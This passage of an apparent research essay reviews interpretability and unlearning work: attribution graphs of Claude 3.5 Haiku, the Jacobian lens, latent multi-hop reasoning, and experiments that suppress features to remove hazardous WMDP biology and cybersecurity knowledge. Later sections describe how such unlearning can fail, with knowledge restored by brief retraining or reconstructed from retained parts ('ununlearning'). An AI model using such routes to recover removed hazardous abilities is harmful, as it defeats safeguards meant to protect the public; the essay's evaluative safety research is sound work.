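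The most detailed traces come from two companion papers by a team at Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. Most of a graph's nodes are features, and its arrows show how much each node contributed to later ones.

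Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at each position. The method replaces the MLPs with something easier to read and leaves attention as it is:

1. Train the replacement. It is called a cross-layer transcoder and resembles an SAE, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rewriting the activations it receives. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
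2. Fit it to one prompt. The researchers run the prompt through the real model, add any difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs back in as "error nodes", and fix attention at the pattern the real model used. The replacement then gives exactly the real model's output on that prompt.
3. Calculate the arrows. The arrow from feature s to feature t has strength a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. With attention fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
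4. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. Group and label what remains. People do this by hand, putting features with related meanings together.
6. Test the graph on the real model. The researchers suppress a group, usually by pushing its activation below zero, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

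The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues used the graphs to predict how strongly one feature influences another, then compared those predictions with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The correlation was 0.72, but the predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

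### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group of features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together activate features that promote "Austin".

Interventions on the real model mostly confirmed this. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

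The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate result and represents it readably, as defenders of feature audits expect. But none of the labelled groups represents the ability to name the capital of a city's state. As in the fudge example, the ability comes from connections between parts the model also uses to answer many other questions. One of the Texas features mainly responds to text about the state's law and government, which has nothing to do with its role here.

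The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. It was too weak to prevent the swap, but parallel paths like this make the necessity step harder to establish. Lindsey and colleagues found them on almost every prompt they studied.

Another of their cases is more encouraging for auditors. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found a group of antonym features that was active in all three languages. When they suppressed this group and activated one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language, although both groups came from English prompts. The features therefore seem to represent an operation, not just its inputs and outputs. However, they had to activate the synonym features at about six times their normal strength, so the model was not in a natural state. Giving opposites is also a common, single-step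 task, so this result is weak evidence about rare combinations.

### Addition from partial answers

Haiku uses several pathways at once to add 36 and 59. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92, which gives the approximate size of the answer. In another, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to features for sums ending in 5, which give the last digit. The pathways combine to give 95.

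When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit pathway failed but the size estimate still worked, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last digit. Almost no features represented the complete answer until the last layers.

A short argument explains why the network needs intermediate features. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If the first number contributes u and the second contributes v, then

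[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But if the feature only adds a contribution from each number and compares the total with a threshold, it will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Those two pairs use the same four contributions, so if both correct totals are above the threshold, at least one of the wrong ones must be too. The network therefore can't compute a general feature for a sum directly from the two numbers. It first needs features for particular pairs, like entries in an addition table.

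These pair features had many uses. The one for 6 and 9 was also active on tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, so the answer was 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. An auditor who had seen the feature only in citations might have labelled it as related to publishing.

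The researchers made mistakes of this kind themselves. Working from sample texts, they first mistook the 6-and-9 feature for a feature of sums that end in 5. They found the error by plotting its activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Few abilities have a complete list of cases to check, so an auditor would usually have to rely on samples.

The graphs contain features for the inputs, partial results and the answer, but none that represents addition in general. The model may still have such a feature, because it must recognise that a citation calls for addition before it can add. Lindsey and colleagues leave the question of how it recognises this to future work.

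### Many small rules and shared parts

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found a similar pattern in four open models, studying individual neurons instead of learned features. They replaced one component's activations at a time with those from a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce most correct answers.

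Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to simple rules, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely. Each rule favours many wrong answers along with the right one, but the right answer gets support from the most rules.

The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. On sums where the rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other rules still supported the right answer. When they instead chose neurons according to the rules relevant to a particular sum, removing 25 per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in the model they tested this way. The ability therefore depended on a group of neurons, but no single type of rule was necessary for it. An auditor who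 suppressed one suspicious feature and saw only a modest loss could wrongly conclude that the feature was unrelated to the ability.

For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 45% of the important neurons mattered only for that operation, and the rest also mattered for at least one other. The researchers chose the categories of rules themselves. They also caution that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

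Later research complicates this account but doesn't overturn it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) warns that the same model may use both rough rules and exact computation. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that models solving word problems first form an abstract representation of the operation, which stays the same when the wording changes. Such a representation is closer to a feature for addition. But *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a small model trained on arithmetic, the last digits of the two numbers could be read from the activations, while the last digit of their sum was nearly absent. Accuracy also collapsed on longer numbers, even with better internal representations of numbers.

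Models also share larger components between tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuits for two tasks with no obvious overlap in language: completing a sentence about two people with the name of the person who should receive something, and giving the colour of an object from a list. About 78% of the circuits' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were common to both. This is weaker evidence against specificity than the reuse of a single addition feature, because an attention head is large and can do several unrelated jobs. But it suggests that switching off whole components to remove one ability would damage others.

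### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph takes a lot of work, so an auditor might prefer a tool that lists the concepts active at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced such a tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a store of information that many separate processes can use. The paper's main result is that the representations a model can put into words play this role inside it.

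A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the lens as

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W · N(J · h))

Here h is the activation at some layer and token, and h_final is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The average is over many prompts and positions. N is the model's rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the current activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes the same tool as a set of directions, one for each token in the vocabulary, so each direction already has a label, unlike the features of an SAE.

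An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the intermediate activation and so mainly estimates the next token. The Jacobian lens also accounts for what later layers usually do with the activation. In the Dallas example, "Texas" would ideally appear on the list in the middle layers, before "Austin". If so, an auditor could watch the model combine two facts without building a graph.

The lens's main limitation is that it has no direction for the many concepts that take several tokens to express, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The same survey says that the lens's lists are noisy in early layers and only repeat the output the model is about to produce in late ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. The addition pathways would probably be hard to see even in those layers, since no token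 means "a sum ending in 5".

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as the best linear approximation to the rest of the network, and finds that it mostly reflects a few concepts relevant to near-future output. The paper also proposes a correction that makes the lens better at reading intermediate concepts. An approximation averaged over ordinary prompts could still miss information that a model uses in an unusual way or much later.

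The lens can therefore help an auditor catch a model combining what it knows when the intermediate result has a short name. It lists contents without showing how they are connected, so "Texas" followed by "Austin" would suggest but not prove that one led to the other. Like any search for intermediate results, it also works only while the model is doing the task, and even then an empty list is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

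### Combining facts without writing the steps

Researchers can also test whether models combine facts internally by requiring an immediate answer. A two-hop question depends on two facts, the first of which identifies the subject of the second. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the model has to find the spouse, known as the bridge, and then the spouse's birthplace.

Real-world questions are poor tests of whether a model can combine facts, because it may have seen the combined fact in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, first released as *The Two-Hop Curse*) by inventing facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about 693 fictional couples and their birthplaces. For 450 couples, the training also included two-hop questions and answers so that the models could learn to combine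 the facts. The researchers used the other 243 couples for testing.

The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. Storing the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help, nor did extra training to represent the bridge between the two facts internally.

The models did better when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Accuracy was low, averaging about 20% across 17 sets of facts, but shortcuts can't explain it because the person was invented for the experiment.

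Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a fact in a form it can output but can't use to look up a second fact. The model learns to output "Hay" after "Russ's spouse is", and separately learns what follows when "Hay" is already in the text. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a version of this for a simplified setting, showing that a model trained separately on A→B and B→C can't go directly from A to C. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the corresponding fault in trained networks, where the lower layers computed the intermediate answer correctly but the upper layers had mainly learned to output it.

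If so, the problem should be easy to fix without teaching the model to reason. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), adding training examples that map each bridge to itself was enough, at least for artificial data. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught real language models false facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a real person, and asked questions that depended on them, such as who that country's head of state was. After ordinary fine-tuning, one model answered 30% of such questions correctly. Its activations for "that person's country" were no closer to the new country than before training.

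Shi then added a training term that pulled those activations towards the model's state when it reads the new country's name. Accuracy rose to 71%, compared with 54% for the same chains of questions with the original facts. The training included no two-hop questions. In a related experiment, restoring the old country's representation cut accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%, depending on the model.

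This is some of the best evidence that a combination can require a particular internal state. It helps the auditor with representation and necessity but not with specificity, because the required state is the model's ordinary representation of a country. It also shows that a model that fails to combine two facts may differ only slightly from one that succeeds, since the failing model could already make the second step.

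Newer models are also much better at combining facts they learned in ordinary training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The questions link facts that rarely occur together, so models should rarely have memorised the answers.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
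|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four facts. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have inflated Gemini's scores, but the chance is small. Even so, the improvement since GPT-4 is large, and these January 2026 results probably understate what the best models can now do.

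### When the steps are written out

A model that writes out its steps doesn't need to hold the combined facts in its activations at any one time. It can write "Dallas is in Texas", then read "Texas" from its own text to recall the state's capital. Each step requires recalling only one fact. The facts are combined in the text, and the ability comes from the model and text together, much as AlphaZero's skill comes from its network and search together.

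The models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment succeeded as soon as they could write because writing the bridge as a word turned the first step's answer into an input for the next, which they couldn't do internally. An auditor could therefore examine every activation during a long task and never find a state that represents the whole procedure. The search might find only familiar features at each step, even if the finished text contained something the auditor was looking for.

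Reading the text is then often a good check, but the text may not describe the computation. After Haiku had added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. It described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph showed a different method. Text can also help a model without revealing anything. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 to the end of Gemini 3 Pro's prompts, the model's accuracy on two-fact questions rose from 46% to 60%. The numbers contained no information about the questions, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute.

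### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of those cases. Most of the published cases involve one or two steps and a short answer. Nobody knows whether planning a long project would look like a longer version of the Dallas question or have its own features for recurring stages.

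The original graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, which is sometimes the most important part. When Haiku correctly answered B to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that it had copied the letter B. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to explain attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and found that certain heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct. Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. The researchers had to intervene on many heads at once, possibly because other heads compensate when one stops working.

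Some computation remains unexplained even with this addition. On a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's response came from. Graphs also normally show only active features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature being suppressed.

It can be hard to tell a missing feature from one that the transcoder has split into pieces. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The model may have no general feature for saying "during", or the transcoder may have divided one into narrower features. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features.

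Above all, each graph describes only one run. The three antonym prompts mean the same thing and have similar circuits, yet of the 27 features in their shared groups, only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to map connections that hold across all prompts. This worked for two-digit addition, where they could test every case, but most of the connections they found elsewhere were hard to interpret. A trace can therefore show that a model uses a certain route to an answer, but it can't rule out other routes or abilities the model wasn't asked to use. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking it safe.

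## Experiments that suppress hazard-related features

To test whether a hazardous ability depends on a dedicated representation, researchers pick features that seem related to a hazardous subject, switch them off or steer the model away from them, and measure what the model can still do.

If a hazardous ability depends on a dedicated internal representation, suppressing that representation should leave harmless abilities intact, even those on the same subject. Suppressing the same number of random directions should weaken the hazardous ability much less. This comparison is essential because almost any large disturbance in the middle of a network makes its answers worse, so a lower score alone is little evidence of a dedicated representation.

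### Necessity and sufficiency on a task with known parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda developed a careful version of this test in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They studied how a small model, GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the lake, Tom gave a towel to". Only three properties of the sentence matter: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. Because the researchers knew this, they could build a reference dictionary by averaging activations over sentences that share a property. An activation a is then roughly

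a ≈ ā + u(repeated name) + u(other name) + u(order)

where ā is the average over all sentences and each u is the typical shift that goes with one property. If â is the reconstruction of a from some dictionary, two tests show whether the dictionary captures what the model uses:

- Sufficiency: replace a with â. If the model still prefers "Anna", the dictionary's features carry enough information for the task.
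- Necessity: replace a with ā + (a − â), which keeps only what the dictionary failed to capture. If the model still prefers "Anna", it was relying on something outside the dictionary.

The researchers also tested control by changing a few features to make the model act as if one property were different. The reference dictionary worked very well for this. SAEs found interpretable features but were worse at controlling the model. Sometimes a slightly stronger concept hid one that mattered to the task, and sometimes an SAE split a binary property into many small features. Either fault could lead an auditor to suppress the wrong features.

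Nobody can list the relevant properties of a hazardous ability in this way, so there is no reference dictionary to compare with. Experiments on hazardous knowledge have instead compared benchmark scores before and after suppression, which is a rougher test.

### A feature that made no difference at zero

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran an early test of this kind on two small Gemma models from Google. They used the biology questions from WMDP. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

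One feature in that model was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. The researchers clamped it to a range of values while the model answered a WMDP question that strongly activated it. At zero, the model still gave the right answer more than 99% probability. That probability began to fall only between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model gave one wrong answer more than 99% probability. Scores on unrelated subjects fell only once the clamp went below −30.

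Clamping the feature at −20 blocked the answer with few side effects, but it did not show that the model needs the feature, because the model answered just as well with the feature at zero. An SAE feature never goes below zero on its own, and this one peaked at about 11 on WMDP text, so a clamp at −20 puts the model in a state it would not normally reach. The clamp adds a large vector that can steer later layers towards another answer without removing any knowledge. The model's confidence fits this explanation, since a model that had lost the knowledge would probably guess.

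Farrell and colleagues also tested two roles of a feature separately. The SAE's encoder determines when the feature is active, and its decoder supplies the direction. They intervened when the selected biology features were active, but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features instead. This made the unlearning much weaker in the newer Gemma model, so the biology directions mattered there. In the older model, the random directions worked just as well. The biology features in that model may have served mainly to detect biology text, with any large enough push then being sufficient for unlearning.

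Suppressing 10 to 50 features at once in the newer model removed much more of the tested knowledge. For a similar drop on WMDP, it harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less than RMU did, but it lowered scores more on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. The researchers used only MMLU subjects they considered unrelated to biology, such as US history and geography, so the scores couldn't show how much harmless biology the model had lost.

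### Projections and larger dictionaries

Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still in the model. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues used SAE features to guide changes to the weights. Their method selects features by comparing how active each one is on text to forget and on text to retain. It then combines the selected features' directions into a subspace, the set of all points reachable by combining those directions, and uses it to steer training. The result is harder to interpret than that of clamping, because training can lower a score in many ways besides removing what the subspace represents.

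Suppression might also fail because the dictionary is too coarse. A single entry that covers both a hazardous topic and a harmless one can't be suppressed without harming both. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They taught the authors to four small models, then suppressed the features most specific to each author to be forgotten. Their measure of selectivity was

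selectivity = (rise in prediction error on the forgotten author) / (rise in prediction error on retained authors)

A value of 1 means equal harm to both.

| Model | 4K entries | 64K entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped most in the two largest models. They also tended to separate forgotten authors from retained ones better. In Llama, the share of active features that responded to both groups fell from 94% to 33%. An auditor who fails to suppress an ability with a small dictionary has therefore learned little about whether the ability has a dedicated representation. This gives defenders of feature audits a good argument, especially since the models they care about are far larger than these.

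But the improvement doesn't establish that the forgotten authors had dedicated features. Hatua and colleagues trained the dictionaries only on text about retained authors, so the dictionaries are unlikely to contain an entry for a forgotten one. The larger dictionaries probably offered better combinations of shared features. Every model also did worse on the retained authors. And an invented author is a small set of recently taught facts, which should be easier to isolate than a skill the model learned throughout training.

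### An audit with random directions

The most informative use of random controls is an audit from November 2026. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, studied LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They tried to remove its knowledge of WMDP-Cyber, the benchmark's cybersecurity part, in three steps:

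1. Score every SAE feature at three layers by its average squared activation on cybersecurity text minus the same average on Wikipedia text.
2. Take the directions of the 64 highest-scoring features at each layer and combine them into a subspace.
3. Train a small add-on to the weights with a penalty of λ times the squared size of the activations' projection onto the subspace. Other training terms protect general text prediction and the model's answers to MMLU questions.

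They then repeated the procedure with two kinds of random subspace. One used 64 features drawn at random from the same SAE. The other used 64 Gaussian directions, which can point anywhere in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space. With λ at 0.2, the results were:

| Directions suppressed | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Cyber points lost per MMLU point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03% | 64.61% | – |
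| Random Gaussian | 32.36% | 62.19% | 4.4 |
| Random SAE features | 30.23% | 61.69% | 4.4 |
| Selected SAE features | 26.82% | 60.34% | 3.8 |

The selected features brought the score almost down to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered MMLU by about four points. But the Gaussian directions, chosen with no knowledge of cybersecurity, produced about two-thirds of the drop in the score, and the random SAE features produced nearly four-fifths. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on finding anything related to the hazard, which a reader couldn't tell from the first and last rows alone.

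The random directions also lowered WMDP-Cyber scores much more than MMLU scores. The training procedure is a more likely explanation than selective forgetting, because it applied the penalty to cybersecurity text while protecting MMLU answers.

Suppressing the selected features lowered the score 5.5 points more than suppressing Gaussian directions, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 8 points. But it also lowered MMLU scores more, so a fairer comparison uses settings with equal MMLU scores. At one such pair of settings, both with MMLU at about 62.7%, the WMDP-Cyber score was 34.17% with selected features and 35.38% with Gaussian directions, a difference small enough to be chance. With much weaker suppression, the averages over three training runs were nearly equal, at 41.17% for selected features and 41.10% for Gaussian directions.

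One later result favours the selected features over Gaussian directions. Using a newly trained SAE at a single layer, suppressing the selected features lowered the WMDP-Cyber score to 40.21%, compared with 42.61% for Gaussian directions at nearly the same MMLU score. This result comes from one run in an exploration that Seo and Kim carried out after seeing earlier results, and the model with the selected features suppressed also gave fewer valid answers.

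The small gap is stronger evidence against this method of finding a dedicated representation than against the existence of one, because the method may have picked the wrong features. Training may also have damaged much more than the chosen directions, since the easiest way to shrink one part of the activations may be to disturb many others.

Seo and Kim identify another way to pick the wrong target. A feature's activation can't be negative, but an activation vector can point strongly against the feature's direction. Suppose the vector lies at +2 along that direction on cybersecurity text and at −3 on ordinary text. The feature looks specific to cybersecurity because it is active only on cybersecurity text. But the penalty depends on the square of the vector's position, which is 4 for cybersecurity text and 9 for ordinary text, so suppression affects ordinary text more. Seo and Kim measured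 this kind of mismatch at two of the three stages of text generation they examined.

The best-scoring features also changed as the model filled in its blanks. Two selections made from different samples at the same stage shared about half their features, but early and late selections shared only 14% to 26%. A list of hazard-related features from one stage may therefore not apply well to another. However, when the researchers matched the suppressed features to the stage, this had no clear benefit over deliberately mismatching them.

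### When the model stops answering

At the setting in the table, the audited model returned an empty response to 91 of 100 cybersecurity prompts when the selected features were suppressed, and to 90 when Gaussian directions were suppressed instead. The original model returned no empty responses.

The benchmark score didn't reveal this because it only compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. In the original model, those letters together typically had 98% of the probability at the point where the answer belongs. Suppressing the selected features reduced that share to 0.22%. The model would then almost never write any of the four letters, but the scoring method still picked the most likely one. The drop may be partly because the term protecting MMLU answers preserved only the letters' probabilities relative to each other, so training could lower all four together.

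A model whose output collapses like this can still have the knowledge. When the selected features were suppressed half as strongly, the model gave empty responses to 87 of the 100 prompts but still scored 33.77% on the full WMDP-Cyber benchmark, well above guessing. It could often rank the right answer first without being able to write it. At the stronger setting, suppressing random directions caused the collapse almost as often, so the collapse didn't show that the researchers had found the source of the ability.

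### Ability, topic or question format

Even a clear drop in a benchmark score can have several explanations. Suppose researchers suppress a model's chess features, and it then fails a multiple-choice chess test. If they have disrupted only its handling of the multiple-choice format, it should still find a good move when asked in ordinary words. If they have disrupted its handling of the whole topic, it should also fail to answer how many squares a chessboard has. If they have removed the ability to play, it should still answer factual questions like that one but fail to find a mate in two.

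Format effects are common enough to matter. After Farrell and colleagues applied RMU to the older Gemma model, it chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. A model that favors one letter will lose points even if it retains the knowledge being tested. Testing every ordering of the options, as they did, and reading free-form answers both help detect this bias.

Topic effects are harder to exclude because most methods choose their features by topic. Comparing cybersecurity text with Wikipedia, for example, favours features that respond to any difference between the two, including technical vocabulary, program code and writing style, none of which is an ability.

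### Redirection behind a topic gate

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, May 2026) introduced GUARD-IT, a method with some of the best scores. In Zephyr-7B, an open model, GUARD-IT cut WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The published figures for RMU on the same model are 28.20% on WMDP-Cyber and 57.50% on MMLU. GUARD-IT therefore removed nearly all of the above-chance WMDP-Cyber score with little loss of general knowledge, which is a far better tradeoff than in LLaDA and is what we would expect if the hazardous ability had a dedicated representation.

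The method first groups the texts to be forgotten by subject and averages the model's activations for each group. When a question arrives, a separate small language model compares it with the groups. If none is similar enough, the main model runs as usual. If one is, the method takes the group's direction, removes the part it shares with retained text, and subtracts the rest from the activation h:

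h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

Here v is the resulting direction, scaled to a typical activation's length, and α sets the strength. The fraction restores the original length of h, so only its direction changes.

The comparison step, or gate, is much of the reason the loss on MMLU is small. It uses the question but not the main model's activations, and any question that doesn't trigger it gets exactly the original model's answer. The MMLU score is therefore weak evidence of how specific the direction is. In tests on TOFU's invented authors, Turani and colleagues removed the gate and merged the groups into one direction. A measure of general usefulness fell from 0.60 to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, and from about 0.66 to between 0.52 and 0.54 in a 3-billion-parameter model. When they kept the gate but replaced the small language model with keyword matching, the method worked about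 as well as before. Much of the selectivity thus comes from recognising a topic outside the main model.

The redirection also contributes to forgetting. The researchers kept the gate but replaced the redirection with an instruction to refuse. On their measure of forgetting, where higher is better, this version scored 0.13, compared with 0.68 for the full method, because refusal left the true answers nearly as probable as before.

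Sample answers from Turani and colleagues suggest that redirection often replaces a fact with a false one. One invented author had a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. After redirection, the 3-billion-parameter model described the mother as a florist and the father as a chef, while an 8-billion-parameter model still gave the correct answer. Turani and colleagues say that the forgotten content remains in the weights. Redirecting activations in a random direction, with the same gate, would help show how much the chosen direction matters. The LLaDA results suggest that a random direction could produce a good part of the effect.

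### The search for a capability subspace

In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026), Das and Roy make the most direct claim to have found where a hazardous ability is located. They argue that earlier projection methods showed only that a subspace was useful for intervening, not that the ability needed it. Their framework, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar wording. This is meant to separate the ability from the topic, which comparisons with Wikipedia can't do.

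LOCUS then swaps activations between the two questions, one component of the model at a time. If s is the correct answer's lead over the other options, each component gets the score

C = [s(hazardous) − s(hazardous, with harmless activation)] + [s(harmless, with hazardous activation) − s(harmless)]

The first bracket measures necessity, and the second measures sufficiency. In the highest-scoring components, LOCUS finds the directions along which the paired questions differ most, removes any part that overlaps with directions used for general text, and suppresses the rest in the weights. A short round of further training then changes about 1% of the parameters in those components.

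In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, suppression lowered average accuracy across the three parts of WMDP from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Suppressing eight directions produced most of the effect. The top-scoring fifth of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect of the swaps. When the researchers intervened on only a few components, the ones they had identified generally had a larger effect than random sets of the same size.

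The effects were also subject-specific. When Das and Roy targeted only the biology part in Qwen3-8B, the biology score fell from 64.8% to 37.8%, but cybersecurity moved only from 61.7% to 61.2% and chemistry from 59.9% to 59.3%. The same pattern held for the other two targets and in two other models. General damage or a broken question format does not easily explain this pattern, since either should have lowered all three scores.

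This is good evidence that the model has directions specific to each subject, but weaker evidence that it represents the ability itself. Preserved performance on chemistry doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge of harmless biology. The harmless partner questions could have tested that, but the researchers used them only to find the subspace, not in the final evaluation. The swaps are also ambiguous. Two questions with different content will usually have different answers, so importing activations from one into the other may remove information about the question's content, whether or not it removes the ability to answer.

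The controls leave a similar gap, because they use random components rather than random directions within the chosen components. The subspaces for different hazards overlap at least 20 times as much as chance would predict, although Das and Roy describe the overlap as small. They report an overlap of 0.08 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas two random 16-dimensional subspaces in Qwen's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by only about 16/4,096, or 0.004. Part of what the hazard subspaces share could be a general signal of hazardous intent, not an ability.

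Accuracy also stayed about 14 points above guessing, and brief retraining restored much of what was lost. The evaluation compared the probabilities of the answer options and did not ask the model to write anything. Qwen still predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before, which is evidence against a general collapse, but LLaDA gave empty responses more often on cybersecurity prompts than on general ones. To test whether the suppressed features represent an ability rather than a topic or a format, the next step would be to have the model write answers to both the hazardous questions and their matched harmless ones, then repeat the test after suppressing random directions in the same components.

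## Experiments that delete facts and test whether they can be worked out again

Researchers can also delete a fact, rather than suppress features, and check whether the rest of what the model knows still implies it. If a model assembles an ability from parts that also serve other purposes, deleting one item should leave those parts in place, and the model, or a person questioning it, could put them together again. These experiments test whether removing the information an auditor worries about also removes the ability to work it out, but they don't look for features. Most use family trees, novels or encyclopaedia facts, where people can check which facts follow from others.

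### Tigers, zebras and perfect deletion

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, explain the problem with a small example. A model knows six basic properties and defines three animals from them:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big, striped and gallops.

Suppose a developer deletes "tiger" perfectly. All five properties that define a tiger remain, because the model needs ears, eyes and a tail for cats, and size and stripes for zebras. Deleting those as well would damage what the model knows about other animals. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask the model to reason about it. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M̂ is the model after deletion, and x is a question about tigers, then

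M(x) ≈ M̂(description + x)

The argument also covers a model that never saw the word "tiger". At best, a deletion method produces the model that the developer would have had by leaving the material out of training, and that model would still have learned about stripes from zebras. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", explicitly states the standard that an unlearned model should match one retrained without the deleted data. The unlearned model should therefore lose an ability only to the extent that the retrained model lacks it, and should still be able to work out anything the retrained model can.

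As with the fudge recipe, an auditor who found no tiger feature would be wrong to conclude that the model couldn't reason about tigers.

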